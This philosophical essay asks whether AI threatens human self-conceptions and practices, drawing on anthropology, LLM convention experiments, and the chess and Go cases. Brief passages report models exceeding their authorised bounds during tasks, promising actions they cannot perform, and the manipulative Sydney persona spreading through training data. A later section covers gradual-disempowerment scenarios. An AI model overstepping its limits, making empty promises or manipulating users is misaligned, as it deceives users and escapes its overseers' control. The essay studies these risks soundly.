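Any attempt to protect a conception of human nature faces the objection that the conception may be false. The pain of giving it up is no evidence that it is true, just as a patient's distress is no evidence against a diagnosis. Weizenbaum accepted this, and he admired people who would rather face a painful truth than live in "a world of ill-disguised illusion".

The objection succeeds against a defence that appeals only to comfort. But a self-conception may be more than a description. Turing pointed out that nobody can prove that another person thinks, and that people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about it for ever. A soprano who has drowned out the altos, for example, apologises without first settling whether they have minds. Sellars went further, arguing that to think of someone as a person is partly to accept duties towards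 them, and Habermas's species ethics likewise concerns how people must see one another to live as equals. On this view, the town's belief that its singers mean what they sing contains a claim about the singers, which evidence can refute. It also contains a commitment to listen to them, ask what they meant, and thank or reproach them for it, which evidence can no more refute than it can refute a practice.

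Evidence can make a commitment pointless, though. It makes no sense to ask for reasons from something that cannot respond to them. If neuroscientists showed that reasons never affect what people do, reproaching a singer would make as little sense as reproaching the weather. So the reply works only if people could still respond to reasons even if the machine picture were true.

Turing's paper suggests that it would. He imagines an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks why it didn't choose a spring day, and the machine replies that this wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that a winter's day would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. A machine that could keep this up would be responding to reasons, at least in its conversation, whatever it was made of. If people are machines, they can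 do this too, and it still makes sense to ask them why they did what they did. Only the claim that people are "nothing more than" machines conflicts with the commitment, since it implies that talk of reasons and responsibility adds nothing. Building a better computer can't establish that describing people as machines leaves nothing out.

Calling a self-conception a commitment does not show that it is a good one. Slave-owning societies also based their treatment of people on ideas about human nature, and those ideas deserved to be abandoned. A commitment therefore needs a moral defence. The commitment to ask for and listen to one another's reasons has a fairly good one, since anybody who argues against it is offering reasons and hoping that someone will listen. This defence doesn't require human beings to be unique, and it would extend to a machine that could really take part in exchanging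 reasons.

The singers who came to think of their songs as patterns of sound may have learned that a voice depends on physical processes from the brain to the throat, which is true. But they also decided that the widow was wrong to hear a message, and nothing they had learned about voices showed that.

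## The view that the two cannot be separated

If a self-conception includes commitments about how to treat people, it is part of the way people live. Some philosophers conclude that a threat to either is a threat to both. Sellars states this view briefly in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, where he calls it obvious that a thoroughly changed self-conception would make man "a radically different kind of man".

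Sellars argues for this from the nature of thinking. To think is to be able to judge one's thoughts by standards of correctness, relevance and evidence, and that requires a whole framework of concepts in which one thought can support or refute another. Sellars holds that people first became aware of themselves through such a framework, which he calls the manifest image. So human beings have never existed without an idea of what they were. He finds it hard to avoid concluding that the step from animal behaviour to human thought was a jump.

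The argument for this view shows only that human beings need some conception of themselves as creatures who can get things right or wrong. People can share that conception while disagreeing about souls, ancestry and much else. A Victorian who changed her mind about human origins after reading Darwin, for example, did not become a different kind of person.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a more detailed case by describing human beings as self-interpreting animals, whose feelings depend partly on how they understand them. A man can be ashamed of his shrill voice only if he thinks a voice expresses something about its owner, such as a lack of manliness. If he stops thinking so, the shame should fade or turn into another feeling, such as annoyance at those who taught it to him. People do sometimes still blush at things they no longer consider shameful, so the link is looser than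 this suggests. Taylor also applied the idea to institutions. People who mark slips of paper and count them are voting only if they have some notion of the difference between free and forced choices.

Ian Hacking, another Canadian philosopher, studied how people change when experts classify them in a new way. He called this a looping effect, because the experts then have to revise the classification to fit the changed people. Quarks, by contrast, do not behave differently when physicists classify them. One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. Psychiatrists had described very few cases before the 1970s, when American clinicians began to diagnose it much more often. Patients learned from doctors, books and television how someone with the condition behaved. At first a typical patient had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was around seventeen.

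### Causes and conditions

Hacking's loops are causal. A new description of people changes how they act, and their actions change the description. The process takes time and needs doctors, television and other means of spreading the description, so someone could interrupt it, and it might not happen at all.

Taylor's point about voting concerns what constitutes a practice, which exists only among people who see themselves in a certain way. Promising is a clear example. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour on Friday that she will bring back his ladder on Sunday. This is a promise only if they both think she can bind herself on Friday to do something on Sunday. If they took her words only as a prediction, and she did not return the ladder, the neighbour could say she had been mistaken but not that she had wronged him.

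Punishment works similarly. A court that regards a thief as responsible may imprison him because he deserves it, while a court that regards him as a faulty mechanism may impose the same sentence to protect the public, as a hospital isolates someone with an infectious disease. Lane takes the general point from the philosopher Julia Hermann, who argues that people can praise and blame one another, and ask one another for moral reasons, only because they recognise one another as morally competent.

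The effect of a threat to people's self-conception depends on whether its link to their practices is causal or constitutive. If the link is causal, the threat puts the practices at risk, but only evidence can show how great the risk is, and there may be time to respond. If the link is constitutive, the practice ends as soon as the belief does. People who no longer believe that anyone can bind themselves have stopped promising, even if they still say "I promise". Researchers could not find a community that had lost the belief and kept the practice. Constitutive links are rarer, though, since a village can bake bread and mend nets under almost any theory of human nature.

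A self-conception can also depend on a practice. For example, nobody could think of himself as a goalkeeper if no one had ever played football.

### Steel axes on Cape York

In "Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians" (1952), the American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp described how a new tool could upset both a way of life and the beliefs that went with it. The paper concerns the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of the Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia, where Sharp had done fieldwork between 1933 and 1935. John Taylor's *Of acts and axes* (1984), an anthropologist's study of the same region, sets out the argument in detail.

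The Yir Yoront used axes with stone heads. The stone came from quarries about 650 kilometres to the south, through a chain of trading partners who exchanged it for spears tipped with stingray spines. The partners met at large ceremonies, and the trade helped draw people there. Older men made and owned the axes, so women, children and younger men had to borrow them. Kinship determined who could borrow from whom, and every loan confirmed the lender's standing. A myth explained where the axe came from and linked it to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan.

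Anglican missionaries then began supplying steel hatchets in large numbers. They sold them in the mission store, paid workers with them, and gave them to anyone they thought deserving, including women and children. Many older men distrusted the missionaries and got none, so they had to borrow them from younger relatives and sometimes from women. Trading partnerships weakened, and men had less reason to attend the ceremonies.

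According to Sharp, the trouble then spread to the people's beliefs about the world. They believed that the order of things had been fixed at the beginning of time, and that myths connected each clan with its totems, which were particular animals, objects and places. No myth explained the steel axe. It could belong to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, whose totems included the stone axe, or to the Ghost clan, whose totems already included Europeans and many of their goods. So many new things were arriving that Sharp thought the myth-makers would never catch up. He wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system", and he predicted that the people would abandon their totemic beliefs entirely.

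In this account the damage begins with trade and authority, rather than with the steel itself, and reaches beliefs last. John Taylor notes that steel hatchets had probably been coming in through the old trading networks long before the missionaries supplied them, and that people had no technical difficulty using them. The older men lost authority because the missionaries gave the hatchets to everyone.

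### What happened to the prediction

In 1968 John Taylor began work at Edward River to see whether Sharp had been right. The settlement, of about 280 people, had grown up around a mission founded in 1938. Taylor's *Goods and Gods* reports that men still owned the axes and women still had to borrow them, that adults and children could name their main totems without hesitation, and that people in the bush behaved as though ancestral powers filled the landscape. Church records had suggested instead that Christianity had replaced the older beliefs, since the chaplains had baptised some 270 people.

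The people had extended their myths to include the newcomers. In one story, two brothers avenge an insult by setting fire to a huge grass hut full of sleeping people. In the version Taylor heard, those who escaped unburnt were white people, and some of those who were charred became the ancestors of other Aborigines. He suspects that someone had added this part to an older story. Not every new thing needed a local myth. When he asked about wild pigs, a man told him that the reserve had no story for them, but that there must be one somewhere, probably belonging to a white man.

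Some practices survived less well than the beliefs. The last initiation ceremony took place in 1946, and people gave up the rites for increasing their food species once the store supplied most of their food. But new technology also led them to create a ceremony from a conception they already held. They used to abandon a hut in which someone died. They could not do this with the modern houses that the government built after a cyclone in 1964, so they began to dance scenes from the old myths to prepare a dead person's house for new occupants.

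Sharp knew that tradition could change. *Cosmos and Society Made Correlative*, a study of another Aboriginal people, the Murinbata, quotes his remark that tradition was "somewhat adjusted" to the present. But he thought it could absorb only small changes, because he saw the totems as a nearly complete catalogue of the world. He had recorded more than 220 of them for a single clan of about forty people. A complete catalogue fails if it has no place for a new object. Taylor thinks the totems instead identified mythical events at particular places, and that owning them justified a clan's claim to its land. Such a system does not need a place for the steel axe, so the connection between beliefs and practices was looser than Sharp assumed.

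This evidence is limited because most of the remaining Yir Yoront settled elsewhere and Taylor worked mainly with their neighbours, the Thaayorre, although Sharp had studied the Thaayorre too and his argument applied equally to them. The survival of people's beliefs also did not mean that they were living well. Taylor reports that by 1988 Edward River suffered from alcohol abuse, violence and the neglect of children, for which tradition had no remedy.

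### After the buffalo

The Crow of the American West lost more, and faster. Near the end of the nineteenth century, under pressure from the United States, they gave up hunting buffalo and moved to a reservation. In the late 1920s, their chief Plenty Coups recalled that his people's hearts had fallen to the ground when the buffalo went away, and added, "After this nothing happened." In *Radical Hope*, Lear (2006) uses this remark to ask how people should face the possible collapse of their culture. Charles Taylor, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, explains why Lear reads the remark as more than an expression of grief.

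A Crow warrior could plant a stick in the ground in front of an enemy and commit himself to defend that line or die. The Crow called such exploits coups, and courage meant this kind of steadfastness in battle. Lear thinks coups mattered so much because a nomadic people had no fixed borders and had to make its rivals recognise a boundary wherever it went. Children of both sexes got their names from famous exploits, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and much prayer concerned success in war.

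On the reservation there was no more war between tribes, so nobody could plant a coup stick. Lear compares two diners. One orders a buffalo burger and learns that the last buffalo is dead. The other lives in a future without restaurants, where nobody can order at all. The Crow warrior was like the second diner. He could still push the stick into the ground, but without tribal warfare it would not mark a boundary, and "nothing can count as counting coups."

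Here a practice was part of the self-conception itself. Nobody had refuted the Crow idea of a brave man, but there was no longer anything a man could do to live up to it. The Crow also had to ask what it now meant to be a chief, or to be a father who could not teach his sons to fight. One woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

The recovery began with ideas. Plenty Coups had reported a dream that foretold the end of the old life and advised the Crow to be like the chickadee, a bird that listens and learns from others. Because the Crow already sought guidance in dreams and respected the chickadee as a source of omens, Plenty Coups could present farming as a way for them to continue as a people. He encouraged young people to go to university and led delegations to Washington that helped the tribe keep large territories. Lear argues that he also showed a new kind of courage,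 the courage to face an uncertain future without illusions or rash outbursts.

The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear does not choose between him and Plenty Coups, though Taylor thinks Lear's account favours Plenty Coups. Someone who agreed with Sitting Bull could say that the Crow had lost their old virtue and given its name to a different one. Lear also relies heavily on one remark by Plenty Coups, that after the buffalo went "nothing happened". Plenty Coups had a long political career after that, so the remark can be true only by the standards he grew up with.

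Taylor doubts that a single loss would do as much damage in a modern society. A violinist who could never again play in a concert would suffer, but could still be a good parent or an active member of a church. Crow society had tied war to nearly everything else, so little was left when war ended.

### Tools and forms of life

Some philosophers of technology argue that human nature and human ways of life have never existed apart from technology, so technology cannot disturb them from outside. *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* (Pavanini, 2024) develops this idea from the work of Bernard Stiegler and Peter Sloterdijk. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, older than the human genus. Once a group relied on stone tools, its skilled toolmakers were more likely to leave descendants, so the tools helped shape the bodies and minds of later toolmakers. Cooking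 changed human digestion so much that people can no longer live on raw food alone.

Pavanini concludes that AI can make people feel diminished only if they imagine that human intelligence arose independently of technology. That seems wrong, because a composer can accept that flint tools shaped her ancestors' hands and still feel diminished when a program writes better music than she does. He also claims that the very idea of humans without technology is contradictory, but this doesn't follow from the fact that humans evolved with technology. Dogs evolved by living with people, yet there is no contradiction in the idea of a dog living without them. His history does show that human nature has never been independent of tools, but not that every tool is harmless, and he says himself that people should judge new technologies case by case.

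Lane connects practices and self-understanding more closely, through Wittgenstein's idea of a form of life. People who argue must already agree about something deeper than their opinions, and Lane calls this deep agreement. For example, two people can dispute whether a nurse was kind only if they mostly agree, in practice, about what counts as kindness. Lane denies that this agreement exists because each person has grasped the same rule, and cites a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has never added numbers larger than 56. Nothing in her past sums or in her mind guarantees that 125 is the right answer to 57 + 68. It is right because a community agrees about what counts as continuing to add in the same way.

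On this view, people's beliefs about human beings and their practices both depend on people continuing to judge alike, rather than the practices resting on the beliefs. When doctors could not agree whether a patient on a ventilator was alive, more medical facts would not have settled the question, because the doctors had no agreed way of applying the word "dead" to such a patient. Lane infers that a new technology is the occasion for a breakdown in agreement, not its cause, and that nobody can anticipate such breakdowns. The case of the steel hatchets partly supports him, since the same tool had different effects depending on who supplied it. But he is too pessimistic about prediction. A missionary who knew how the Yir Yoront lent their axes could have guessed what would happen when he gave hatchets to children.

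Lane's view also makes some losses hard to recognise. He says that if a community ultimately accepts a response to disruption as appropriate, that response counts as the right way to have gone on all along. Suppose people gradually stopped asking one another for reasons, which is close to what Habermas feared, and came to find this normal. By Lane's test, they would have made no mistake. He treats whether a change is progress as a question for ethics, but the people answering it would belong to the changed community.

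### Whether dependence erases the distinction

Two things can depend on each other and still be different, so a practice and the conception behind it do not always have to disappear together. There are no debtors without creditors, but a law that cancels all debts helps debtors and hurts creditors. At Edward River, young people still knew their totems more than twenty years after the last initiation, much as the town in the earlier example could keep its idea of singing after its choir closed.

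A defender of the view could reply that people's real self-conception shows in what they do, not what they say. A judge might tell his friends that criminals are faulty machines, then ask a defendant the next morning whether he has anything to say for himself, and listen to the answer. The defender would say that the judge still sees the defendant as responsible, whatever he claims to believe.

This makes the view almost impossible to refute, but it may also make it empty. If seeing defendants as responsible just means treating them as responsible in court, then to claim that punishment depends on this self-conception is only to claim that punishment depends on itself. If the self-conception is instead what the judge says over dinner, his conduct in court shows that punishment can continue without it.

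The claim is better understood as one about holding people responsible, a general attitude that appears in punishing, promising, thanking, apologising and much else. A community could abolish punishment and still have the attitude, but it could have none of these practices without it. A technology that destroyed the attitude would therefore end them all. A technology that changed only the theories people profess would not, unless those theories gradually wore the attitude away. Whether theories have that effect is a causal question, which arguments about the meaning of "promise" or "punish" cannot answer.

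Where the harm begins also matters, even when it spreads. The missionaries could have let the older men hand out the hatchets, which might have preserved much of their authority without requiring anyone to change a belief. The Crow had no such remedy once there were no battles left to fight, so Plenty Coups had to find another way for them to be brave.

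## What an AI would have to be or do to threaten a way of life

AI might upset a community by changing what people do, as steel hatchets did among the Yir Yoront, or by acting more like a rival people, as the United States did toward the Crow. Lo Presti thought that machines without sapience do not in themselves threaten human ways of life. Whether he is right depends on how far AI systems already share in norms, and on which kinds of damage they could do only by sharing in them.

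### Conventions among machines

Groups of language models can settle on a convention that nobody gave them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025) describes a naming game among 24 copies of the same model. At each step, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings and instructions to collect as many points as it could. The instructions did not mention a larger group.

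Each group nevertheless settled on one letter, which varied from group to group. Groups using three of the four models reached agreement by the fifteenth round, while those using Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agents settled on some letters more often than others. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, their first choices were almost evenly split. An agent that had matched its partner nearly always kept its letter, and one that had not nearly always switched. But by their third meeting the agents chose M 56 per cent of the time, because they went back to M more readily than to Q. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases. With the letters reversed, it went back to Q in only 45 per cent. Over many meetings, differences like this gave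 the group a preference that nobody could have found by asking a single agent to pick a letter.

Agents that always used the other letter could also overturn an established convention. Depending on the model and the letter, this took from 2 to 67 per cent of the group. In a similar experiment with people, it took about 25 per cent.

The size of a group of AI agents can also affect what it agrees on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on eleven pairs of words, and simulated very large groups from each model's probabilities of choosing a word. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". As groups grew, chance played a smaller part, until every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This took only two agents for one model and pair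 of words, and about ten thousand for another.

### Whether the agents hold one another to anything

People can share a convention without thinking it wrong to depart from it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a way to identify norms without looking into anyone's mind. Under its definition, a regularity is a norm if the members of a group keep it going by affecting something that the others act as if they care about, and if a similar group could have settled on a different one, as countries have with the side of the road they drive on. Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at one waterhole have no norm of drinking there, because each would do so whatever the others did. Trading firms that race to have the fastest connection do react to one another, but speed is not a norm among them either, because competition drives every such market to the same result.

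By this definition, the agents in the naming game had a norm, except in groups so large that only one outcome was possible. But most people mean more than this by holding one another to a norm. A conductor would eventually correct a soprano who kept coming in early, but the agents had no way to object. Both partners lost the same 50 points for a mismatch, whichever of them had departed from the group's letter, and an agent that failed to match changed its own letter. When a large enough minority kept using a different letter, everyone else switched to that letter.

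Other experiments let agents reward or punish one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund and join an institution whose members paid to reward or punish others. Models that reason at length before they answer tended to let others contribute. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents could choose someone to punish, propose a rule for the community and vote on it, although their instructions had already made them altruistic or selfish. Anagnou and Salge also describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues with agents instructed to be bold and vengeful. In two of its ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished themselves.

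These agents came closer to holding one another to a norm, since they could single out an offender. But the experimenters also supplied the goal, usually a score. Anagnou and Salge point out that such studies show models can maintain a norm when they have an incentive. The studies do not show which norms models would develop on their own.

Models do seem to bring some social tendencies with them. In a study by Bito and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge discuss, models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models sided with their colleagues more often under social pressure, for instance when the ballot carried their name or the vote would count in a performance review, even though no colleague could actually do anything to them. Anagnou and Salge think models pick up such concerns from human writing. According to *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment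 in AI Agents Societies* (2026), if enough agents in a group start out with an opinion, the group can even end up supporting an opinion it would have rejected had it started evenly split.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that posts with potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that the agents were replying at all because an instruction file has them check the site every thirty minutes and urges them to "be the friend who shows up". A rebuke also matters only if it changes behaviour, and Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may apologise and then carry on as before.

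The clearest case of machines constraining one another's behavior involves no language. Anagnou and Salge cite experiments in which Calvano and colleagues let learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with the same setup, they arrived at a range of prices. Few people would say these programs had accepted a standard, but in a real market their customers would still pay more.

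### Giving and asking for reasons

Brandom's standard is much stricter than this, since it requires speakers to stand by their commitments when challenged. Philosophers disagree about whether language models meet it, partly because they disagree about whether having a commitment means behaving in a certain way or holding a certain position among other people.

*Asymmetric Communication* treats undertaking a commitment as a matter of one's position among other people. When someone makes a claim, others can challenge her, penalise her and stop taking her word. Models are not in this position, so no performance, however impressive, could show that they undertake commitments. Evidence that models can partly predict their own behaviour, or describe habits they acquired in training, does not show it either. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could put machines in this position.

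This is stricter than the unrestricted Turing test, which Brandom accepted as a criterion of sapience. It also makes the answer depend on what people do. Suppose a company let customers hold its agent to what the agent said, and withdrew the agent's authority whenever it failed them. The agent would then have something like the required position, even though its workings had not changed.

Leighton takes a more generous view in *Do LLMs Speak?*, calling models norm-sensitive, because they respond to correction and repair misunderstandings, but not norm-responsible, because they do not treat what they say as their own commitments. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia will apologise and say Canberra when a user corrects it, but it may say Sydney again in a new conversation. A model with a lasting memory might not repeat the mistake, but Leighton replies that retrieving an earlier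 statement differs from treating it as binding. That is true, though it would be hard to say what an agent still lacked if it retrieved its promises and reliably kept them.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*, where they argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Brandom's own theory of meaning gives some support to the case for language models, because it explains a sentence's meaning by its place in a network of inferences, and written text is full of inferences. But his theory also takes account of what speakers perceive and do. According to *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), models that learn only from text therefore fit a more extreme theory than his, while models that also handle images might fit his.

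In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) consider it unclear whether models take part in such a network or only simulate doing so, without the normative force. They also warn against assuming that a model trained to predict text can do nothing else.

Two recent experiments suggest that models recognise the rules of assertion more reliably than they follow them. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tests which of four sentences models would let an imaginary speaker say in each of twelve situations. Their answers best fitted the rule that people may assert only what they believe. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as an offer to check back tomorrow from a program that stops when the conversation ends. When they had no suitable tool and nobody had told them so, four small open models made such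 promises in 45.9 per cent of their responses. A leading model did so in only 4.4 per cent, because it put the request off or asked a question first. Even when a tool would have let them keep a promise, all the models sometimes promised without using it.

Current models therefore handle the norms of conversation skilfully, but there is only weak evidence that they are committed to what they say. Whether they are committed matters less for ways of life than Lo Presti's argument suggests. Suppose a model argues that the choir's dislike of vibrato is mere snobbery, and the singers are convinced. They have changed their standards for a reason, whether or not the model was committed to it. A pamphlet whose author died centuries ago can persuade people in the same way. A machine would need sapience only to be a party to the dispute, one that the singers could bargain with or blame.

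### When people stop doing a thing

In 2026 several developers reported that models had exceeded their authorised bounds while pursuing tasks people had assigned them. An AI does not need to be sapient to conflict with people in this way over how a task is done. Systems that do exactly what people ask can also cause damage.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how machines could displace people across the economy. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. A firm that keeps its people out of loyalty then has higher costs than its rivals and loses customers. AI does not have to do better work than people to displace them. The paper notes that people were already using AI for stories, songs and pictures when the best human work was still superior, because AI work was cheap and they could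 tailor it to themselves. Together, these small choices by buyers can leave a practice without income, pupils or an audience, even if nobody wants that result.

The buyers may themselves be AI models. In a study described by Anagnou and Salge, Laurito and colleagues gave language models pairs of product descriptions, scientific abstracts and film summaries, with one of each pair written by a person and the other by a model, and asked them to choose. The models chose the machine-written version more often than human raters did. A film festival that let models select its films might therefore favour machine-written ones, whatever its audience preferred.

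Earlier machines moved people into new kinds of work, which gives some reason to hope that AI will too. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a calculator did the arithmetic but left people to decide when arithmetic would help, whereas AI can increasingly do both. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before machines can do everything. Good wages today would therefore not refute their prediction, but this also makes it hard to check in time.

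New jobs do little to preserve a practice. A weaver who becomes a clerk still has an income, but she no longer weaves. More importantly, a practice can survive on the margins of an economy, and even flourish among the people who keep it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and ties between tribes are in some ways stronger than ever, although their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

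### When nobody passes the skill on

A practice is in more danger when people lose the ability to do it. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits made an early version of this argument in *AI Is an Existential Threat* (Scientific American, 2023). He argued that as people leave more everyday judgements to algorithms, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, they will gradually lose the capacity to make them, because judgement needs practice. He also thought that recommendation systems reduce the role of lucky accidents in people's lives, and that ChatGPT was putting an end to the writing assignments through which students learn to think critically. In his view, humanity would survive these changes, but its way of existing would be poorer.

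He contrasted these losses with predictions of catastrophe, which he dismissed partly because AI could not plan or make broad judgements. That claim is now out of date, since AI agents plan and carry out long tasks. His argument about skills does not depend on that claim, and it applies more widely now that people can hand over more of their decisions.

People who lose a skill also become less able to teach it. Loan officers who rarely judge applications have little to teach their trainees, who learn to operate the AI system instead. Eventually nobody at the bank can tell when the system is wrong, and the bank has lost both the skill and its standard of good judgement.

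Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline can begin before the machines are good enough. If people expect AI to take over a task soon, firms stop training workers for it and students choose other subjects. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. A student might give up translation because she expects machines to do it. If enough students do the same and the courses close, publishers will depend on machines even if these turn out worse than everyone expected.

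Losing a skill is not always harmful, however. Few people can shoe a horse now, and most are no worse off for it. Eisikovits's argument requires judgement to be worse to lose, and it plausibly is, because people use it in nearly every practice, including when they decide how far to trust a machine. But he offers no measurements of its decline. A loan officer who no longer handles routine applications might spend the time on difficult ones and get better at them. Lucky discoveries are not a skill, and a recommendation system can also produce them, by leading someone to music she would never have found otherwise. If a skill does decline, a community can reverse the decline while it still has people who can teach it.

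### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues worry most about people losing influence over society as a whole. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. They suspect that this need may matter more than votes do, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

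If AI systems take over work and decisions, institutions will rely less on people. Strikes lose their force when machines can do the strikers' jobs. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Companies that gain from the change can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder for governments to stop. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but decide very little. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

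An AI does not have to want power or understand what it is doing to threaten a way of life. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as caused by many systems together.

People could also lose their influence over culture. A custom that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but it might survive if machines could pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but nobody had planned its spread.

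Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out politics, since every feedback loop makes matters worse and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He expects people to organise for and against AI, cling to what they are attached to and resist when they feel pushed.

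Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that pressure in one area spreads to the others, which shows that resistance would be difficult but not that it would fail. Jedlička's objection makes the outcome less certain, but it doesn't make it safe. He expects major social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, and fighting over AI could also ruin a society's way of life, even if using it did not.

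Oil states offer a partial test, because they can raise money without taxing most people's work. Some give their citizens little say, but Norway has remained a democracy, so institutions can outlast some of the needs that helped to create them. But oil states still need people to work as clerks, doctors and soldiers, whereas the state Kulveit and colleagues describe might not.

They also measure how well institutions serve people by whether people get what they want, and they admit that culture shapes those wants. If AI-made entertainment changed people's preferences, a country could satisfy everyone's new preferences and still lose most of its old practices. Conversely, people with no influence over the economy might keep singing, but only while whoever controlled the land and energy left them enough to live on.

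These forms of damage require very different things of an AI system:

| Route | What the AI needs | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming a rival community with its own standards | Sapience, including commitments that it stands behind | Models respond to correction, but Leighton and *Asymmetric Communication* deny that they undertake commitments |
| Changing a convention by persistence | The ability to repeat a choice until others adapt | Flint Ashery and colleagues observed this among AI agents, with no people in the groups |
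| Conflict over means | The ability to choose its own means to an assigned goal | Developers reported cases in 2026 |
| Displacement | Work that buyers accept, even if it is only cheaper | People already use AI for songs, stories and pictures, but this alone does not show that a practice has ended |
| Dependence | Help good enough to rely on, or a reputation for it | Scientific American and Kulveit and colleagues give arguments but no measurements of lost skill |
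| Loss of influence | The ability to replace people in most work and government | Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, and no state has yet stopped needing its people |

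## Whether practices survive when machines do them better

Chess players have lived with stronger machines for longer than almost anyone else. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2006 a program running on a personal computer beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik. People still play chess, which shows that a practice can survive when machines do it better.

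Chess has grown since machines surpassed human players. Chess.com announced in April 2025 that it had 200 million members, though many of those accounts are surely idle. There were about 900 grandmasters in 2005 and more than 1,700 by 2021. Stronger machines plainly did not prevent this growth, but they probably didn't cause most of it. The pandemic kept people indoors in 2020, and a television drama, *The Queen's Gambit*, made chess fashionable that autumn. Top professionals have done less well. Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for 3 million dollars in 1990, while Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju played for 2.5 million in 2024, which was worth far less after inflation.

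When machines outperform people at a practice, those people may lose in four ways. Others may no longer need them for *results*, such as theorems. They may lose *understanding* of the results or of how to reach them. The *institutions* that give them jobs, credit and training may weaken. Their *self-image* may suffer even if nothing else changes.

Chess has lost little in any of these respects. A win still means that one person beat another without help, because the rules forbid computers. The ban has become harder to enforce now that a phone plays better than the world champion, and some organisers check players with metal detectors. Players can test any idea against a program in seconds, though top players also have to memorise long sequences of opening moves checked by computer. Some have taken up a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, which makes most of this memorising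 useless. Gukesh, who won the world title at eighteen, trained without chess programs until he was about as strong as a grandmaster, because his trainer wanted him to learn to think for himself first.

### Go after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". AI may not have been his only reason. He was 36, no longer the top-ranked player in Korea, and in a dispute over money with the Korean Go association. But in 2024 he told The New York Times that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his entire world, and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

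Lee's loss was one of self-image. He could still play, win tournaments and earn a living, and he understood Go as well as before. He was also wrong that nobody could defeat the machines. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a leading program in 14 games out of 15 by exploiting a blind spot that another program had found. This was probably not the kind of victory Lee had in mind, and he did not come back.

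Meanwhile other professionals were improving. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little for decades and then rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were better than the new moves they had tried before.

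Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, found a similar improvement in 749,190 professional moves from the years around the release of a strong public program. The improvement was largest early in the game and among younger players. Openings are also the easiest part of the game to memorize, so some of the gain may be memory. Both studies use a program to judge moves, so players who copy programs automatically score well. This is a fair measure of strength, since the programs do win, but it can't show whether players know why their moves work. Lee has complained that AI has taken much of the creativity out of Go.

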